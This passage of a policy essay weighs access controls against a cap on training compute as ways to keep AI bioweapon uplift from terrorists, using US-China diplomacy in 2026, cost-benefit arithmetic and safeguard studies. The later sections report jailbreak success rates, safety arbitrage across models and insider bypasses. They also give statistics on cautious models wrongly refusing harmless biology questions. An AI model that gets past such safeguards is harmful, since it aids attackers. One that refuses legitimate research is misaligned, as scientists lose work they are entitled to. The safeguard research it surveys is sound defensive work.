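Bessent gave more detail on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. In the weakest-link account, such exchanges are useful because each state's effort depends on what it expects from the other. But Bessent also said Americans should "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries.

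Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). At the same gathering, Trump opposed global regulation of AI. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts his warning that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call for human control.

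The most specific commitment to come out of Shenzhen concerned armed forces. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Reuters, via AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Even if both sides keep to it, the agreement covers what states do with AI and does not change terrorists' access to models.

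In the same interview Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. He was in effect accusing China of being the weakest link. But a better American model doesn't protect against attackers who use a Chinese one unless the Americans also use it to strengthen their defences.

### No agreed limit on training

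None of the measures announced between May and November limits how much compute either country may use to train a model. Lonergan writes that the September dialogue and incident channel would not restrain innovation in either country and include no enforcement or verification. Lonergan classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other, and distinguishes such measures from arms control.

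US and Chinese officials have also resisted a general slowdown. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that Bessent made no commitment to limit advances in AI, and that in September China's foreign ministry dismissed calls to slow work on the most advanced models. Trump said in an interview that he did not "mind guardrails" but did not want regulation to leave the United States far behind China.

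Some governments use training compute in their domestic rules, but only to select models for extra scrutiny. GCSP describes thresholds near 10²⁶ FLOP in South Korean law, a Chinese standards framework and a draft US bill. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. The order rejects mandatory licensing.

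In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Such limits help the United States stay ahead of China, while an international cap on training compute would restrict the United States too.

The events of 2026 support the claim that rival states want to keep dangerous models from terrorists and look for ways to do so without capping their own training. They don't show that these methods will work. They are also weak evidence that either government compared safeguards with a cap and found them sufficient, because both would probably have rejected a cap for competitive reasons whatever they believed about terrorists.

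### Statements outside the summits

The Chinese government has named terrorists more directly in its policy documents than in its agreements with Washington. In the Global AI Governance Initiative (2023), it called on states to work together to stop terrorists, extremist forces and international criminal groups from misusing AI. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025), which a national standards committee helped to draft, lists the risk that extremists and terrorists could use AI to gain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

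The framework's first version, from 2024, advised developers to exclude sensitive data about such weapons from training. This limits training, but only its data, so a developer could follow the advice and still train a model of any size.

Agreement on the danger extends well beyond the two rivals. GCSP finds that almost no government disputes that AI could help terrorists with biological and chemical weapons, though its article promotes an international compact on extreme AI risks, which gives it a reason to emphasise agreement. It also finds that governments agree most strongly on testing for dangerous capabilities before release. Such testing does not limit how large a model anyone may train.

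### Differences in exposure and capacity

States that share an interest may still value it differently. A government that expects terrorists to attack its rivals will spend less on preventing an attack than one that expects to be the target. Contagion narrows this gap, but an epidemic would still do more damage in countries with weak health systems than in those that could quickly produce a vaccine.

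States also differ in their capacity to regulate and enforce. Qi Haotian, another Chinese contributor to the Brookings-Tsinghua collection, writes that many developing countries have little such capacity, though they are heavily exposed to AI-enabled crime and misinformation. Qi wants the United States and China to help them build it. On the weakest-link account, the two powers have a selfish reason to do so, since a group could plan an attack on either of them from a country that cannot supervise its laboratories or computer networks.

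Qi also insists that controls leave room for development, and Zheng says the aim should not be to constrain each other's AI. Both can therefore share the fear of terrorist misuse and still reject limits on training.

### States that support armed groups

States often arm groups that other states call terrorists, which makes the common interest seem less plausible. Iran has long supplied Hezbollah in Lebanon. The United States gave Stinger anti-aircraft missiles to fighters in Afghanistan in the 1980s, then tried to buy back the unused ones in the 1990s because it feared where they might end up.

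Sponsors have been much more cautious with weapons that could kill very large numbers of people. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013) that a sponsor could not count on staying anonymous after a nuclear attack, because investigators usually trace major terrorist attacks to the group responsible, and few states could plausibly have supplied the weapon. A sponsor would also give up control over when and where the group used the weapon.

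The argument carries over only partly to AI. Giving a terrorist group access to a model is less incriminating than giving it a warhead, and the sponsor could plausibly claim that the group found the model by itself. An engineered disease might also be harder to trace than a bomb. But a contagious agent could spread back to the sponsor's own population, so states have a strong reason to withhold help with epidemics and a weaker one to withhold help with chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

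Governments also disagree about who counts as a terrorist. In 2020 the United States removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant group that China blames for attacks, from one of its terrorism lists. Such disagreements would complicate Chan's proposal to share information about dangerous users, because each government might suspect the other of using the exchange to pursue political opponents. Lonergan notes that China sees AI partly as a threat to the security of the regime and the party, which may make American officials more suspicious.

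### Suspicion of the other side's motives

Some American politicians regard the talks as a risk. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that China might not be a trustworthy partner and that a dialogue would probably involve intellectual property theft. Senator James Lankford supported the talks, saying that both countries face threats from the technology.

Chinese state media and commentators show similar distrust. According to Asia Times (2026), they said the Trump administration wanted the September talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and they expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI. Bessent had given them some grounds for this view. In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026). In the May interview he said the United States would put its own best practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out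 to the world".

This kind of suspicion favours narrow cooperation. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical practices on shared risks, including weapons-related misuse, that leaves out export controls and open-model policy. Those omissions make agreement easier, but they also mean the talks would not address open models, which terrorists could use without any company's supervision.

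Each government can check some of the other's safeguards without asking permission. American researchers can send test requests to a public Chinese model and count how many it refuses, and Chinese researchers can do the same with any American models they can reach. Outside researchers cannot see whether a company monitors its accounts, acts on warnings or protects its weights from theft. Each side needs the other to provide that information, and the 2026 agreements do not require either to do so.

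## Why would states prefer controls on access to a cap on training?

Access controls let a government keep a capable AI model from terrorists while using it in its own economy, laboratories and armed forces. Under a cap on training compute, neither would have the model. A cap also requires rivals to inspect each other's data centres, whereas a state can adopt access controls alone and still gain some protection. By rough estimates, the extra protection a cap offers against terrorists is worth less than the AI progress it would prevent, unless the expected attack is about as damaging as COVID-19 or access controls work much worse than governments hope.

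### Separating the danger from the benefit

Governments let factories make explosives, which mining companies need, but license the buyers to keep explosives away from bombers. Licensing helps because the danger depends on who has the explosives. The danger from terrorist uplift likewise depends on who uses a model, so a state can in principle remove much of it by controlling access, while keeping the model's other uses.

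MacCarthy and Schonander recount a practical example of access controls, the handling of Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026. In April Anthropic announced that Mythos had found unknown flaws in software and that the company would not release the model publicly. It gave access to selected organisations, a group that grew to 150 in 15 countries, so that they could strengthen their systems. In June it released Fable 5, a version with safeguards that block sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. Three days later the US government restricted foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public. By mid-July the government had lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved US users.

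These measures controlled who could use the models but did not limit training. They also served American competitive interests, since Chinese institutions got no access. That makes them weak evidence of how much the US government fears terrorists, but they show that a government worried about a model can restrict access to it and still let its own institutions benefit.

Both governments value those benefits highly. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considers whether AI could bring a second "Great Divergence", historians' term for industrialising countries pulling far ahead of the rest. It describes the administration's aim as American dominance in AI through faster innovation, more infrastructure and deregulation. The American think tank NIPP expects great powers to need their own cutting-edge AI for economic and military reasons. Few governments with that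 outlook would give up better models to solve a problem they think they can solve by vetting users.

Access controls don't perfectly separate legitimate users from dangerous ones. A filter that blocks dangerous questions about viruses also blocks some vaccine researchers, and vetting takes time and money. Access controls also do nothing about the harm states might do with the models they keep. A government may fear its rival's armed forces more than it fears any terrorist, and that fear could justify an arms control agreement, but this reason for a cap is separate from terrorism and would need its own defence.

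### What rivals would have to verify

Under a cap, each side gives up something valuable, so each wants proof that the other has done the same. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how the United States and China might provide that proof.

Plans to verify a cap on training begin with finding the chips. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Governments could start this immediately if they were willing to admit the inspectors. Chips that report their own location would be less intrusive, but engineers would first have to make them much harder to tamper with.

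The inspectors would then have to establish that nobody is using the known chips for a large training run. A data centre could keep a register of what its chips have done, and inspectors could repeat a sample of that work to check it, but they would need a facility that both governments trusted not to leak secrets. Another method limits how much data can flow in and out of each group of chips. Developers could still use the chips to answer users' questions, but they could not efficiently combine the groups to train a large model. Developers can spread a run across several sites, so inspectors might have to watch clusters of 5,000 chips or fewer.

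Scher and Thiergart judge this second task difficult and say most of the methods need years of research. They still think strong political will could make verification feasible, because physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Finke suggests that states had such will when they accepted international nuclear inspections, because they strongly believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. Fear that terrorists will use chatbots is unlikely to create the same will in governments that see an easier remedy. American distrust of China makes it even less likely. NIPP, for example, accuses Beijing of taking the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to avoid the obligations.

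A state can benefit from access rules without inspecting its rival. If the country with the best model guards it well, terrorists have to wait until someone offers a comparable model with weaker protection. In the meantime, the country can still use its model. Capping training alone would be much worse for a country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The United States would then have given up its lead for a short delay.

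### Qi, Zheng and two American positions

Qi Haotian and Zheng Lefeng, the two Chinese contributors to the Brookings-Tsinghua collection, want states to restrict what terrorists can access without limiting national AI development. They were replying to Chan's proposals for cooperation, and neither directly discusses a compute cap. They write as individuals, so their essays are evidence of what Chinese specialists find acceptable but do not commit the Chinese government.

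Zheng begins with nuclear nonproliferation, which kept weapons from terrorists through tight control of materials, legal duties on states and a shared conviction that nuclear terrorism was intolerable. Zheng doubts that this method would work for AI, because models, data and computing power are already spread through the civilian economy, so quantitative limits cannot be as effective as controls on uranium were. Zheng therefore wants governments to avoid "comprehensive technology denial regimes" and focus on preventing the most catastrophic uses. Zheng thinks the two powers can cooperate on this subject more easily than on military or economic affairs, because it requires little restraint in their own AI programmes.

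Qi gives a different reason for narrow controls. He thinks the worst risks come from combinations, such as a biological design tool being available where laboratories are poorly supervised and materials cross borders easily. A government can reduce such a risk by supervising laboratories better or tightening border controls, without restricting the tool. He recommends better institutions and technical safeguards "rather than imposing broad limitations on capability diffusion", partly because AI drives growth in poorer countries. This reasoning counts against both a cap and crude access rules. A rule that shuts out all foreigners would keep a model from terrorists, but also from the developing countries Qi wants to help.

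Zheng hopes for agreed red lines that grow into a multilateral system, but MacCarthy and Schonander would have the governments promise each other even less, with neither a binding treaty nor shared norms for now. They favour what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls a "parallel" approach, where each country explains its methods and adopts whatever it finds useful, without making its own safety measures conditional on the other's. Access controls suit this approach because a state has its own reasons to keep dangerous customers out. Few states would limit their training unless their rivals did too, so a cap does not suit it.

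They contrast their view with that of Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants the talks to produce some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Support for limits on development therefore extends beyond the movement to halt superintelligence. But McGuire's position isn't specific to terrorism, and he also wants tighter export controls to preserve the American lead.

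### An illustrative calculation

Whether a cap is worth adding depends on how much risk remains with access controls in place. The values below are illustrative, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack if states applied no controls | 1% |
| *D* | Damage from the attack | $1 trillion |
| *a* | Share of the risk that access controls remove | 0.8 |
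| *c* | Share of the remaining risk that a cap removes | 0.5 |

The yearly benefit of adding a cap is *p × D × (1 − a) × c*.

The first two terms give *R*, the expected harm with no controls, which is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion a year. Access controls remove $8 billion of that, leaving *r* at $2 billion. A cap removes half of the remainder, so its benefit is $1 billion a year. If states had no access controls, its benefit would be $5 billion a year.

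The cost of a cap is what the world loses by having less capable AI, and economists disagree widely about how much that is. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collects forecasts in which AI adds between 0.1 and 30 percentage points to yearly growth over the next decade. If the lowest forecast is right, and a cap prevents only half of the gain because existing models stay in use and small ones keep improving, the world loses 0.05% of its output in the first year. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so the loss is $60 billion, or 60 times the benefit.

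Even this figure is too low, because lost growth accumulates. If the world loses 0.05 percentage points of growth every year for ten years, output in the tenth year is about 0.5% lower, a loss of some $600 billion in that year alone.

A much stricter limit could cost far more. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a RAND study (Sytsma, 2025), models two economies, one that restricts AI to tools that assist people and one that also uses autonomous agents. The second grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average, with a median difference of 2.6 points. To justify giving up agents until 2045, the restriction would need other benefits worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP. The study assumes that developers solve the safety problems and that the transition costs little, so it probably overstates the loss. The restriction it models is on the kind of AI people may use, and a compute cap would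 match that only roughly.

### The damage at which the answer changes

With the other values fixed, *p × (1 − a) × c* is one in a thousand, so a cap breaks even when an attack does 1,000 times as much damage as the cap costs per year. For a cap costing $60 billion a year, that is $60 trillion of damage.

COVID-19 was a disaster of about that size. *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) cites estimates of $13.8 trillion in lost output, $10 trillion to $17 trillion in future earnings lost through school closures, and 7 to 13 million excess deaths. It values each life at $1.3 million, a global average based on what people will pay to reduce small risks of dying. These losses total $33 trillion to $48 trillion. A later chapter, *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics* (Glennerster,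 Che and colleagues), puts excess deaths at 27 million by the end of 2023, which would raise the total to between $59 trillion and $66 trillion. The Lancet Commission report *Global health 2050* estimates the worldwide welfare loss at 39% of 2019 income, or roughly $34 trillion.

The table compares the break-even damage with this range of $33 trillion to $66 trillion. It applies growth forecasts made mostly for the United States to the whole world.

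| Progress a cap forgoes | First-year cost | Break-even damage | Compared with COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the lowest forecast (0.1 points) | $12 billion | $12 trillion | Well below |
| Half of the lowest forecast | $60 billion | $60 trillion | Near the top of the range |
| Half of an OECD forecast (about 0.5 points) | $300 billion | $300 trillion | About 5 to 9 times as large |
| Half of a Goldman Sachs forecast (1.5 points) | $900 billion | $900 trillion | About 14 to 27 times as large |

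So a cap that costs very little could be worthwhile even if it only prevented attacks less damaging than COVID-19. Under mainstream growth forecasts, it would have to prevent a catastrophe several times worse than COVID-19.

The calculation also counts losses to the whole world, but governments mostly weigh their own countries' losses. The United States would bear a large share of the cost of a cap because it leads in AI, while every country would share the protection from pandemics. The national case for a cap is therefore probably weaker than the global one.

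### How realistic the values are

A 1% yearly chance of an attack on the scale of COVID-19 is a pessimistic assumption, because it means terrorists with AI would cause such pandemics about as often as they occur naturally. Glennerster and colleagues calculate from four centuries of epidemics that a pandemic at least that severe has about a 1% chance of occurring each year.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the risk from lone attackers who try to start an epidemic in more detail. It multiplies how many people could make a virus, how many would try, how many would escape detection and how often the disease would spread. Righetti considers a future AI that enables a further 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps them plan the attack. Without new safeguards, this AI would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic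 from 0.15% to about 1%. In the simulations, expected deaths rise from about 2,000 to about 14,000 a year, and Righetti values the additional 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion.

If that $100 billion replaces *p × D* in the formula, a cap is worth $10 billion a year. This figure is very uncertain, since Righetti's range of $10 billion to $1 trillion gives benefits from $1 billion to $100 billion. If AI also helped attackers find new viruses, the central estimate of the harm would rise to $440 billion and the benefit of a cap to $44 billion. Both central estimates of the benefit are below the $60 billion cost, but the top of either range exceeds it. Six experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the model gave broadly similar estimates, mostly a little lower. Righetti concludes that the danger calls for targeted safeguards that preserve AI's benefits to science and medicine, and compares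 them to requiring seatbelts instead of banning cars.

The closest published figure for *a*, the share that access controls remove, is a forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts estimated the yearly risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. It fell to 0.4% if developers also kept their weights closed and resisted attempts to bypass safeguards, and companies that sell synthetic DNA screened their customers and orders. Those measures would remove about 89% of the added risk. However, some of that reduction comes from DNA screening, which controls materials rather than access to AI, and the forecast doesn't measure how well safeguards perform in practice.

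The value of *c* may be the least certain, because a cap leaves existing models in use and may do little to slow progress in training methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined the compute needed to develop important training techniques and found that a cap as low as the compute used for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half of them. If methods keep improving under a cap, models trained within it will eventually have the dangerous capabilities, and *c* will shrink each year unless governments lower the cap or also restrict research. One half is a generous starting value for *c*, given how cheaply people can already retrain some biological AI models.

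### Damage on the scale of a pandemic

The most serious objection to the argument is that a pandemic could be so destructive that even a small remaining risk justifies a cap. The calculation partly supports this objection, because with damage of $33 trillion to $66 trillion, the illustrative cap is worth $33 billion to $66 billion a year, a large sum for any government.

Rare extreme events strengthen the objection. *Pandemic risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2017) estimated that influenza pandemics cost the world an average of about $500 billion a year, with most of that expected loss coming from rare, severe ones. Glennerster and colleagues put the expected loss from all pandemics at $712 billion a year, but they assumed that none would be deadlier than the highest credible estimate for the 1918 influenza. A pathogen designed to kill might be worse. Suppose nine attacks in ten did $10 trillion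 of damage and the tenth killed 770 million people, a loss of about $1,000 trillion at $1.3 million a life. The average loss per attack would be $109 trillion, almost all of it from the one extreme case, and that would be enough to justify a cap costing $60 billion a year.

However, greater damage makes every protective measure more valuable, including those less burdensome than a cap. Raising *a* from 0.8 to 0.9 would halve the remaining risk, as the illustrative cap does, and states could keep training. A government that fears a terrible pandemic should therefore improve access controls first, and turn to a cap only when further improvements become impossible or more burdensome than a cap.

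States can also reduce the damage an attack would do. Glennerster and colleagues estimate that the world could prepare to vaccinate 70% of its population within six months of a new virus appearing. This would cost about $60 billion up front and $5 billion a year afterwards, and the expected gain over waiting for a pandemic would exceed $500 billion. The United States would have a net gain of $61 billion even if it acted alone. These estimates concern natural pandemics, and an attacker might choose a disease that is hard to vaccinate against. But the preparations would be useful even if terrorists never attacked, and any reduction in *D* lowers the benefit of a cap proportionally.

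This reply is weakest for a disease that could kill a large share of humanity, because people reasonably refuse to weigh such a loss like any other. Someone who thinks AI will soon let terrorists make such a disease, and that no access control can be good enough, has a coherent case for a cap. That case depends on a capability nobody has demonstrated and on the assumption that a cap would stop it.

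### Adding up several reasons

Several reasons can together justify a cap on training even if each is too weak to justify it alone. For example, a cap that costs $60 billion a year and prevents $10 billion of harm from terrorists is still worthwhile if it prevents more than $50 billion of harm from other causes. The argument about terrorists does not rule this out, because it covers only one kind of harm.

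For each kind of harm, advocates of a cap still have to count only what less burdensome measures would leave. Unemployment insurance might deal with much of the harm from lost jobs, for example, just as access controls deal with much of the harm from terrorists. Mixed motives also create a practical difficulty because, as Finke points out, the signatories must agree on why they are limiting AI before they can agree on when to relax the limit. A government that signed because of terrorists might want to raise the cap once safeguards improved, while one that feared losing control of AI would want to keep it.

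A cap adopted for fear of losing control of AI would also reduce terrorist uplift, as Scher and colleagues expect. This reduction would impose no extra burden, but the fear of losing control would already justify the cap, so the example does not make terrorism a strong reason for one. The added benefit could still decide a close case or persuade governments to set a slightly lower limit.

### If access controls fail without warning

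Governments may not know that access controls have failed until an attack. A thief could copy a model's weights unnoticed, or someone could privately share a way around the safeguards. Suppose there is a 10% chance that controls rated at 0.8 actually remove nothing. The expected value of *a* then falls to 0.72, and the damage at which a $60 billion cap breaks even drops from $60 trillion to about $43 trillion, which is within the range for COVID-19. If the controls were certain to remove nothing, it would drop to $12 trillion.

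Controls can also weaken gradually even if policy doesn't change. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models how the cost of reproducing a capability falls after one developer demonstrates it. As hardware gets cheaper, methods improve and knowledge spreads, more groups find the capability worth acquiring, and enforcement may eventually fail to keep up. On this account, export controls and rules on cloud access can delay the spread of a capability but cannot contain it permanently.

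A cap would provide some insurance, since thieves cannot steal a model that nobody has trained. Governments would have to agree it before a failure, because negotiation and verification would take years and stolen copies would remain in circulation. But the falling costs that Sytsma describes would also erode a cap, and a state could break one in secret. Sytsma recommends using the time gained from access controls to protect the later steps towards an attack, especially the scarce inputs needed to turn an AI capability into a harm. Those inputs may remain controllable after the models no longer are.

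## How well do deployment safeguards and access controls work?

The most cautious closed models refuse nearly every dangerous biological question asked plainly. Other leading models answer many of the same questions, and skilled testers have found ways past even strong safeguards. Nobody has measured *a*, the share of the terrorist risk that safeguards and access controls remove. It is probably higher for small groups than for states, because a small group can make only a few attempts and each one risks detection.

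### How a company handles a dangerous request

If a user asks a closed model for help making a virus more contagious, the model itself will usually refuse, because its developer rewarded such refusals during training. These refusals add almost nothing to the cost of running the model, but the model learned them from examples and may fail to refuse a request that looks different from those examples.

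Most leading developers therefore add filters, or classifiers, which are separate AI models that check the conversation. An input filter can stop a request before the main model answers, and an output filter can cut off an answer partway through. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a two-step system in which a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology and a slower model checks whether the answer would be dangerous. Some filters redirect the request instead of blocking it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a less capable model answers when a user asks Fable 5 about certain risky topics.

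In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much protection filters add to a model's trained refusals. They made 10,000 automated attempts to get past the safeguards of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time when the model had only its trained refusals and 4.4% of the time when it also had filters. The filters increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by about 24%.

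AI companies can monitor accounts for patterns across many conversations. One question about growing a virus may come from a student, but a month of questions about obtaining, growing and spreading one is much more suspicious. The company can then suspend the account and, in serious cases, tell the police or other companies.

Anthropic's threat intelligence report of September 2026 describes this last stage. Between December 2025 and August 2026, the company disrupted the misuse described in the report, and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). The report includes five cases of biological research, after which Anthropic banned accounts and strengthened its safeguards, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. WDBO reported that in one case, users asked Claude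 to help make a virus more harmful.

These cases show that monitoring finds some worrying users, but not how many it misses. Volz explains in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Anthropic also could not tell whether the research was legitimate, because the same work can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. Only one of the misuse cases in the report involved a Fable or Mythos model. These models' stronger safeguards may have deterred people, but Fable had also been on sale for only part of the period.

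The failures of these layers are related, since a request that gets past trained refusal because it looks innocent may get past the filters for the same reason. If the failures were independent, a request with a 10% chance of getting past trained refusal, a 10% chance of getting past the filters and a 50% chance of escaping monitoring would have a 0.5% chance of getting past all three. Because they are related, the chance is higher than that.

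### The cost of false alarms

Dangerous users are very rare, so even an accurate filter mostly flags harmless people. Suppose one conversation in a million is dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of dangerous conversations but also flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million conversations, it will flag about 10,000 harmless ones and probably the single dangerous one. A company could not treat all of those users as suspected terrorists. It could block the answers automatically, but that would inconvenience thousands of legitimate users for each dangerous one.

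When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the model's safeguards, which also cover cybersecurity, triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions and would sometimes block harmless requests. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), the company reduced the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. This shows that a company can change its safeguards greatly within two months, and that customers' complaints give it a commercial reason to loosen them. The change may not have made the model more dangerous, since nearly all of the blocked requests may have been harmless.

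### BioTIER's test of 52 models

The broadest comparison of refusals comes from SecureBio. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, tested 52 models from 10 developers on 542 questions. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the questions, and each question had to pass three rounds of expert review. They fall into three sets:

| Set | Questions | Content | Who should get an answer |
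|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | The narrow range of knowledge most useful for causing a catastrophe | Nobody, apart from researchers who test safeguards |
| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | 149 | Research methods with notable potential for misuse | Verified scientists |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including harmless questions about risky subjects | Everyone |

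A model available to the general public should therefore refuse the 398 questions in the first two sets and answer the other 144. Marshall and colleagues asked each model every question ten times, without disguising the request. Three other AI models then judged by majority vote whether each answer contained the requested information.

Refusal rates on the 398 dangerous questions ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Eight Claude models refused more than 90%, but Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused only 41.1%. Among open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B had the highest refusal rate, at 47.1%.

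Wrongful refusals were much less common. Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions. The main exceptions were the most cautious Claude models, with Sonnet 4.6 answering 76.3% and Opus 4.7 answering 78.7%. Most of the questions they wrongly refused were about risky subjects, so a biology student would rarely notice the problem, but a researcher working on dangerous viruses might notice it often.

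Marshall and colleagues tested four of the models again on 2 July 2026, a few weeks after their first test. Three had changed substantially:

| Model | Dangerous questions refused, first test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* attributes Gemini's improvement to refusals that Google added to the service around the model. Gemini still answered nearly all of the harmless questions, so better protection doesn't always mean more wrongful refusals. Because these safeguards can change after a model's release, a government cannot rely on one test at release.

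Marshall and colleagues also found that most of the 52 models answered every question on one theme in the highest-risk set. The theme, which they do not name for safety reasons, accounted for 42% to 45% of the dangerous questions that the four most cautious models answered. Developers can fix such a gap once a test has exposed it, but until then an attacker would meet few refusals from any company's models.

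The results also suggest that safety arbitrage (switching to a less restricted model) would be easy. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous questions, and adding five other models raised the total only to 388. The four models in the July test, all closed, together answered about 60%. Opus 4.8 answered no question that the other three all refused.

BioTIER measures whether a model answers its questions, which is only loosely related to uplift. It does not check whether the answers are correct, so a permissive but weak model may look more dangerous than it is. It also leaves out long conversations, other languages and deliberate attempts to bypass safeguards, so a high refusal rate may overstate the protection against a determined user. But it doesn't measure account monitoring either, which might catch someone who asked hundreds of such questions.

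### Company reports and government tests

All three leading American developers report that they take biological risk seriously. Marshall and colleagues summarise their assessments of models from the first half of 2026, which newer models have since replaced. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as having "High" biological and chemical capability, which requires safeguards under the company's policy. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3.1 Pro fell below the company's critical level but applied protections as a precaution. Anthropic applied its stronger protections to Opus 4.8 because the model could plausibly meet the company's lower threshold, CB-1.

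The July refusal rates for these three models were 52.3%, 73.5% and 95.0%. Models with similar statements in their system cards can therefore behave very differently towards users. Part of the difference may reflect disagreement about which questions are dangerous, and OpenAI may rely more on monitoring than on refusal.

Anthropic describes its protections in the most detail. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, lists real-time filters, controls on who may bypass them, security against theft, and a bug bounty that pays outsiders to report ways past the safeguards. Anthropic judged the remaining catastrophic risk from known weapons to be "very low but not negligible." Anthropic kept Fable 5's biological safeguards for Fable 5.1, released in September 2026.

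Government testing is more independent. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that its experts had got past the safeguards of every system they tested. But the time they needed to find a general way past the biological safeguards rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart. Needing seven hours would not stop a skilled and determined attacker, though few terrorists have the testers' expertise.

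Companies still decide which models the institute can test before release. Anthropic reportedly left it out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so for one of its models (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). METR tested the model's ability to speed up AI research, but Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks. Foreign governments and the public have to rely mostly on the company's own judgement of its strongest models.

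### Who may use Anthropic's Mythos models

Access controls apply before a user sends any request. The simplest is an identity check, which may require an official document, a payment card or proof of employment. Identity checks give investigators a name and make suspension more effective, because a banned user cannot open a new account just by giving another email address.

Vetted-access programmes are stricter. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations doing beneficial work in biomedical research or cybersecurity to apply for Mythos.

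Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives the main terms of access. Life scientists apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program and security teams through a separate cyber programme. By default, customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to monitor their use. According to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*, Anthropic says that this helps it detect new kinds of attack and reduce false alarms, and that it will not train models on the data. The company is also preparing an automatic monitoring system that leaves conversations on the customer's own computers. Mythos costs the same as Fable, $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output (a token is a short piece of text), so price is not the barrier for unapproved users.

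A company that vets users can restrict what the public can get from a model and still help a vaccine laboratory. This weakens one argument for upstream limits, which is that safeguards can reduce danger only by making a model useless to scientists.

But Marshall and colleagues point out that an approved user may share a password, an impostor may fool the people who check applications, and some institutions supervise their staff poorly. They add that verifying someone's identity doesn't verify their intentions. Chan and colleagues warn that insiders can bypass verification and monitoring. The army scientist whom the FBI held responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters might well have qualified for a programme like Anthropic's.

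The risk that a dangerous person gains access grows with the number of approved organisations. Suppose each organisation has a 0.1% chance per year of letting such a person use its account. The chance that at least one does so in a year is about 14% with 150 organisations and about 63% with 1,000. A company that widens access to support more useful research therefore needs better checks or closer monitoring to keep the risk the same.

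### Protecting the weights from theft

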